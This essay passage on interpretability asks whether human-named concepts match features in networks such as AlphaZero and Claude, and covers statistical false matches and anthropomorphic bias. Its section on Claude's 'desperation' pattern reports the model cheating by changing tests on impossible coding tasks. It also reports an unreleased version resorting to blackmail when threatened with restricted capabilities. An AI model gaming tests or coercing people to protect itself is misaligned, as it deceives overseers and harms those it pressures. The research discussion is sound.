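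In medicine, the independent evidence could come from patients' later health or from laboratory tests. *A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models* (2026) tests, without using pathologists' labels, whether a pathology model has a feature that tracks cell identity. A feature that passed such a test could be medically meaningful even if no pathologist had a name for it.

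Someone would still have to work out what the new feature means. *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues, 2026) uses vision-language models to automate this step for tissue images, which could save experts a great deal of time. But these models learned to describe tissue from existing descriptions, so they may give an unfamiliar pattern the nearest familiar name. A feature in M − H would then look as if it belonged to M ∩ H.

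The line between the two sets is also less clear than the notation suggests. Provoking a pawn weakness with a bishop is a familiar idea in human chess, but using it to prepare a queen sacrifice with long-term benefits seemed new. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero's advantage often lies in when it applies a concept and how much weight it gives that concept. An expert could therefore recognise every part of a feature without understanding how the network's use of it differs from a human's.

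### Studying human experts with tools from AI research

Researchers have also used methods common in AI research to study people. Rahman, Mishra and Hu (2025), in *Reversing the Lens*, studied the operators of an X-ray laser at the SLAC laboratory in California. The operators adjust 27 settings to make the beam as intense as possible, and nobody knows the best way to do it.

The researchers searched about 350,000 log entries from 2009 to 2022 for mentions of these settings. They divided the operators into novices with less than a year's experience, intermediates with one to four years, and experts with more than four. For each group they drew a network in which each setting was a point, and two settings had a stronger link the more often they appeared together. They then used an algorithm to look for communities, which are sets of points with strong links to one another and weak links to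 the rest.

The settings formed three communities in all three groups of operators, and almost every setting fell into the same community each time. Specialists identified one community as steering the beam and another as controlling its energy and compression, while the third contained all the other settings. Within the communities, settings were more closely linked among more experienced operators, with the biggest change between novices and intermediates.

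As in the chess sorting study, people had the broad categories well before they became experts. But the logs record what operators wrote, which may differ from how they think. The three communities may also reflect the design of the laser, since operators have to adjust some settings together regardless of what they understand about them. If the experts' logs contained more entries, that alone could have made their links look stronger.

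The results could still be used to test a network trained to run the laser. A researcher could measure which settings the network treats as related and compare the pattern with the operators' logs. Finding the same three communities would be weak evidence of expertise, because novices have them too. The network would have to match the experts' finer pattern of links within each community more closely than the novices'.

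## What are the risks of reading human concepts into a model?

A researcher who compares a network with human experts may see expertise that isn't there, or miss expertise that takes an unfamiliar form. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2026) calls the first error anthropomorphic bias, which means attributing human abilities to a model without good evidence. It calls the second anthropocentric bias, which means judging a model by human standards without good reason, and so dismissing real abilities that differ from ours.

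As an example of anthropomorphic bias, suppose AlphaZero sacrifices a pawn and a grandmaster explains that it recognised the weakness of Black's king. The explanation could make sense as chess and still be false about AlphaZero. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, points out that much of AlphaZero's strength comes from its search. If it chose the sacrifice because the positions that followed had a better average score, the program may contain no stored reason for the choice.

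Top players didn't play moves like AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, but AlphaGo won the game. Calling the move a mistake because top players wouldn't play it would have been wrong, and an example of anthropocentric bias. A less obvious example is the study by Lomasov and colleagues, which judged a chess network by its results on Chess960 without comparing them with human results.

Unequal test conditions can make language models look less capable than people. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people outperformed models on sentences with several nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. A model can also give a wrong answer despite having a sound method, because another process overrides it. In the chess model Leela, for example,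 the last layers can replace a correct move that an earlier layer favoured.

Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that a model lacks real competence if it succeeds by a different method from ours. For example, a chess network that doesn't share a master's short-term memory limit may have no use for chunks, but that wouldn't make its understanding of chess any worse.

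### How a feature gets the wrong name

Anthropomorphic matching means treating a partial resemblance between a feature and a human concept as proof that they are the same. It can happen through a series of steps that each seem reasonable. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a chess network represents the initiative, which a player has when making threats that the opponent must answer.

1. The researcher lists 50 concepts from chess books, including the initiative. Patterns that the books don't describe can't appear in the results.
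2. The researcher measures how closely every feature in every layer tracks each concept.
3. For each concept, the researcher reports only the feature that matches best.
4. The researcher names one of these features "initiative".
5. When the feature is active before a pawn sacrifice, the researcher writes that the network gave up the pawn for the initiative.

The last step relies on everything chess players know about the initiative, but the researcher has tested only a correlation. The feature might just count how many of the opponent's pieces are under attack.

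The match might even be due to chance. Suppose the network has 1,000 features that have nothing to do with the initiative, and the test gives a false match 1% of the time. The researcher should then expect 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 false matches. If the features are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. Searching for all 50 concepts would produce about 500 false matches. Bouzid and colleagues' sparse autoencoder (SAE) for chest X-rays had 16,384 features, and with that many unrelated features the researcher should expect about 164 false matches for each concept.

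The best of these matches can look impressive when the test set is small. With 100 positions, the best of 1,000 independent features unrelated to the concept would typically have a correlation of about 0.32 with it, compared with about 0.03 with 10,000 positions. Larger test sets therefore reduce much of the risk of chance matches, but they don't remove confounds. A feature that tracks castling will still match king safety, no matter how many ordinary games the researcher adds.

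### Guarding against false matches

The simplest correction for a search is to divide the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false match at 1% or less, the researcher has to test each of the 1,000 features at a false-positive rate of 0.001%. A test this strict will miss some weak but real matches. Alternatively, the researcher can retest the ten apparent matches on new positions. If all ten are false, an average of 0.1 should pass again.

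The researcher can also choose the layers, thresholds and scoring method using one set of concepts, then apply them unchanged to a held-out set. Some of the held-out concepts should be meaningless, such as whether at least half of 20 randomly chosen squares are occupied. If the network matches these as well as it matches the initiative, a match is weak evidence of chess knowledge.

An untrained network is another baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study in which neuroscientists showed a dead salmon pictures of people in social situations. Standard analyses of its brain scan found regions that seemed to predict social emotions. The paper warns that probes, SAEs and even causal analyses can similarly produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It recommends testing each explanation against explicit alternatives, which in this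 example would include the number of pieces under attack.

The most demanding remedy is to write down predictions before testing the feature. In a chess network, a feature labelled "initiative" should be active when a player is behind in material but making threats, and inactive when a player is comfortably ahead and making none. Strengthening it should make the network favour forcing moves. Passing these tests is much stronger evidence for the label than being the best match among thousands of features.

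### Human terms in AI research

The language of the field may encourage this kind of matching. Ibrahim and Cheng (2026), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, measured how often researchers describe models in human terms. They hid words such as "model" or "system" in the abstracts of papers and used a language model to estimate which pronoun would fit the gap:

score = log(probability of "he" or "she" / probability of "it")

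Ibrahim and Cheng counted an abstract as anthropomorphic if at least one sentence scored above zero, which means that a human pronoun fits better. In the ACL Anthology, a large archive of research on language processing, the share of such abstracts rose from 5% in 2007 to 11% in 2022. Interpretability had one of the highest rates of any subfield, along with ethics and dialogue.

Their figures for more recent computer science preprints are less clear. In the text, the share among papers on language models rises from over 40% in January 2023 to 48% in December 2024, but the accompanying chart's scale stops at 30%. The upward trend is therefore more reliable than the levels. The score also measures only wording, and a researcher can write that a model "knows" an opening without believing that it knows things as a person does.

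Ibrahim and Cheng are more concerned about five assumptions behind the wording:

- Human-like methods are the best way to train models.
- Models have to reason about human values to be safe and helpful.
- Researchers should measure models' abilities in the ways they measure people's.
- When a model behaves like a person, the same intentions and moral judgements apply.
- Talking to a model is like talking to a person.

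The assumption about intentions matters most for naming features. A researcher who describes a model's false statement as deception is likely to look for a "deception" feature, and will find a candidate if the search is large enough. Ibrahim and Cheng suggest considering other descriptions, such as the model playing a role that the prompt set up. They don't want researchers to give up human analogies, which have inspired useful methods such as having models work through problems step by step.

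### Do models need new words?

Better statistics can't add a concept missing from the researcher's list. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people need new words for machine concepts. They start from the premise that humans and machines divide up the world differently, even where their concepts seem to overlap.

Hewitt and colleagues use the example of the "sentiment neuron", a unit that OpenAI researchers found in 2017, whose activation tracked reasonably well whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would call its concept "sentiment" with a subscript M for "machine", to remind readers that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways that nobody has yet worked out.

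They also taught a language model new words. Using examples of preferred responses, they trained only the list of numbers that represents each new word. One word let them control the length of the model's answers, and another let them control the variety. A third stood for what the model treats as a good response, and using it in prompts helped to show which qualities the model treats as good.

Hewitt and colleagues argue that existing words are not enough, even if a longer description can express any new idea, because long descriptions are hard to combine. The word "house", by contrast, is easy to build into "houseboat" and "courthouse". Similarly, the words "fork" and "pin" let chess players discuss complicated positions quickly.

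This is a good argument for new words once people understand the concepts, but it is less useful for working out how to reach that understanding. A chess player who learns "fork" from examples can then recognise new forks, but a word that works in a prompt may control the model without teaching a person anything. Hewitt and colleagues cite the lessons from AlphaZero as proof that grandmasters can learn machine concepts, but that experiment was too small and loosely controlled to prove it. Readers can also easily ignore a subscript, and many will probably treat machine sentiment as human sentiment anyway.

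### Can everything in a network have a name?

New words for a model's concepts won't help if much of what the network does isn't divided into concepts. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* accepts that networks represent many features as directions in their activations, but doubts the strong claim that they represent nearly all features this way. It also doubts that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand in isolation.

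A program that repeats an operation ten times needs a counter, which corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. If a network had a similar component, a researcher who looked only at the inputs that activated it would struggle to name it.

A complete list of names could also hide how a network works. Suppose a network represents coloured shapes with three features for colour and three for shape. A large enough SAE might instead learn nine features, one for each combination, such as "red circle". All nine names would be accurate, but they would obscure that the network represents colour and shape separately.

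Some knowledge may have no feature of its own. The essay borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of tacit representation, in which a system behaves as if it knew a rule without storing the rule. A chess network might move knights correctly through many small mechanisms, none of which represents how knights move. People may be similar, since some accomplished musicians can't read music, and the chess masters whom de Groot and Gobet questioned almost never mentioned chunks.

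The essay predates Cammarata's argument that most neurons have one main function. If Cammarata is right, the weak claim becomes more convincing and the strong one somewhat more plausible. But even when individual neurons have clear functions, the network can represent a rule through the interactions of hundreds of them. This matters for safety because finding a feature for deception is useful, but checking every named feature and finding none for deception doesn't show that the model won't deceive.

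### "Desperation" in Claude

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a study of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, is a harder case because human words guided the search but the researchers also ran causal tests. The researchers looked for emotion concepts because training encourages a model to act like a character with human-like traits, so the model may develop internal machinery that imitates parts of human psychology.

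*The Anthropic Problem*, a critical online commentary, describes how the researchers started with 171 emotion words, had Claude write stories about characters who felt each emotion, and recorded its activations. They then looked for the same activation patterns when Claude was doing other things.

In The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?*, Nicole Rust writes that the "desperate" pattern became active when Claude had used up much of its computing budget for a task. It was also more likely to be active when Claude faced an impossible programming task and cheated by changing the tests. When the researchers activated the pattern artificially, Claude cheated in situations where it normally wouldn't.

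The commentary's objection is that a search based on human emotion words will inevitably find human emotions. This is a fair criticism of the list, because the search couldn't have found a state with no human name. It is less convincing as a criticism of the causal result, because nothing about the method guaranteed that a pattern taken from stories would affect cheating on programming tasks.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) gives three conditions for saying that an activation represents a property. The activation has to carry information about the property, the model has to use that information, and changing the activation has to be able to make the model treat an input as having the property when it doesn't. The "desperate" pattern plausibly meets all three conditions for desperation, but also for "this task is failing"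 or "few options remain", since these usually occur together with desperation. The experiment supports the claim that this pattern influences cheating, and it would support that claim equally well if the pattern had a different label.

Calling the pattern "desperation" helps us predict what will happen in new situations. A desperate person has a lot to lose and few ways out, so the pattern should also appear outside programming. It did when a user threatened to restrict the capabilities of an early, unreleased version of Claude, and the model resorted to blackmail. We couldn't have predicted that as readily from the label "this task is failing".

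A less specific label than "desperate" might predict cheating just as well. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) derived emotion directions from 211,225 labelled texts. The directions formed a rough circle on a plane of valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how intense it is), and the plane could be used to influence several kinds of behaviour. If "desperate" encourages cheating only because it is unpleasant and intense, then "terrified" should have a similar effect. Comparing the effects of emotions from the same part of the plane would show whether the more specific label is justified.

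Strong interventions can also change behaviour by damaging the model. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), pushing a model towards joy left its writing fluent, but pushing it towards anger produced incoherent text full of garbled profanity. Pushing the model equally hard in random directions would help separate the effect of an emotion from the effect of damage.

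### Whose state is it?

A concept's label can be badly wrong even when a well-controlled experiment shows a causal effect. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) built a direction from passages about pleasant and unpleasant states, such as contentment and dread. They told a model it was visiting two zones with meaningless names and had it describe each one six times. They had the model process the text again, pushing its activations along the direction only during the passages about one zone. They then stopped the push and asked the model which zone it would like to continue in.

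The text was the same for every push, so only the stored activations could explain a change in the model's choice. In five of the seven models, a more positive push reliably made the model favour that zone. Pushes in random directions had much smaller effects. Readers might naturally conclude that the model remembered feeling good there.

But the effect was about as large when the passages described someone else's visit, and also when the model predicted the choice of a third person who had been to neither zone. Berg and Kaiser conclude that the models stored the pleasantness as a property of the zone, rather than as a record of how they had felt. The causal result still holds, but it would have been wrong to call the cause "the model's feelings".

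Researchers could run a similar test on Claude's "desperate" pattern by giving Claude an easy programming task while a user describes their own desperate situation. If the pattern becomes active and Claude cheats more, the pattern represents desperation in the conversation, no matter who is desperate.

Anthropic uses the term "functional emotions" and doesn't claim that Claude feels anything. Rust compares the term to a laptop's "memory", which stores information without any experience of remembering, but adds that a different word would probably be better. The comparison makes the term sound safer than it is, because many more people would readily believe that a chatbot suffers than that a laptop experiences remembering. *The Anthropic Problem* proposes calling the pattern "learned avoidance" instead, but compares it to a trauma response, which is another human concept.

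### The case for starting with human concepts

Researchers probably have to start from human concepts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that every explanation depends on the concepts its audience already has. Even an SAE, which uses no labels, is built on the assumptions that features are directions and that only a few are active at once. Millière and Rathkopf also accept that research must begin with human abilities, as long as researchers treat them as a guide to what to look for and not as a requirement. Researchers can then revise their list of concepts as evidence comes in, as happened when Litman's "fork detector" became a "knight move auditor".

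People and networks may also develop similar concepts because they face similar problems. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that training data reflects structure in the world, and that a network must learn some of that structure to handle new cases. They conjecture that people can understand what such networks learn, and admit that the whole project depends on this being true.

AlphaZero provides some of the best evidence for shared concepts because it learned without human games and still came to value the chess pieces much as people do. Claude's emotion patterns are weaker evidence because Claude could have picked up the categories from the human writing it learned from. But learning from human writing also makes a human label more likely to fit a pattern in Claude than one in a network that has never encountered human language or play.

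Hewitt and colleagues doubt that human and machine concepts will converge. They expect the gap to widen as machines surpass people, because people can't already have the concepts behind abilities they lack. In chess, where machines surpassed people long ago, both views seem partly right. Probes still find the concepts of material and king safety in AlphaZero, but the program often applies familiar ideas when a grandmaster wouldn't.

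Some sceptics go further and argue that the best models will always be too complex to understand. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replies that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, whose complexity hasn't discouraged biologists. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that complete access doesn't guarantee understanding, because researchers already know every number in a network and still can't explain what it does. But access makes it much easier to correct a wrong name for a concept. A researcher can test a network, but not a grandmaster, on the same position a thousand times, changing one pawn or one activation each time, with no memory carried over between trials.
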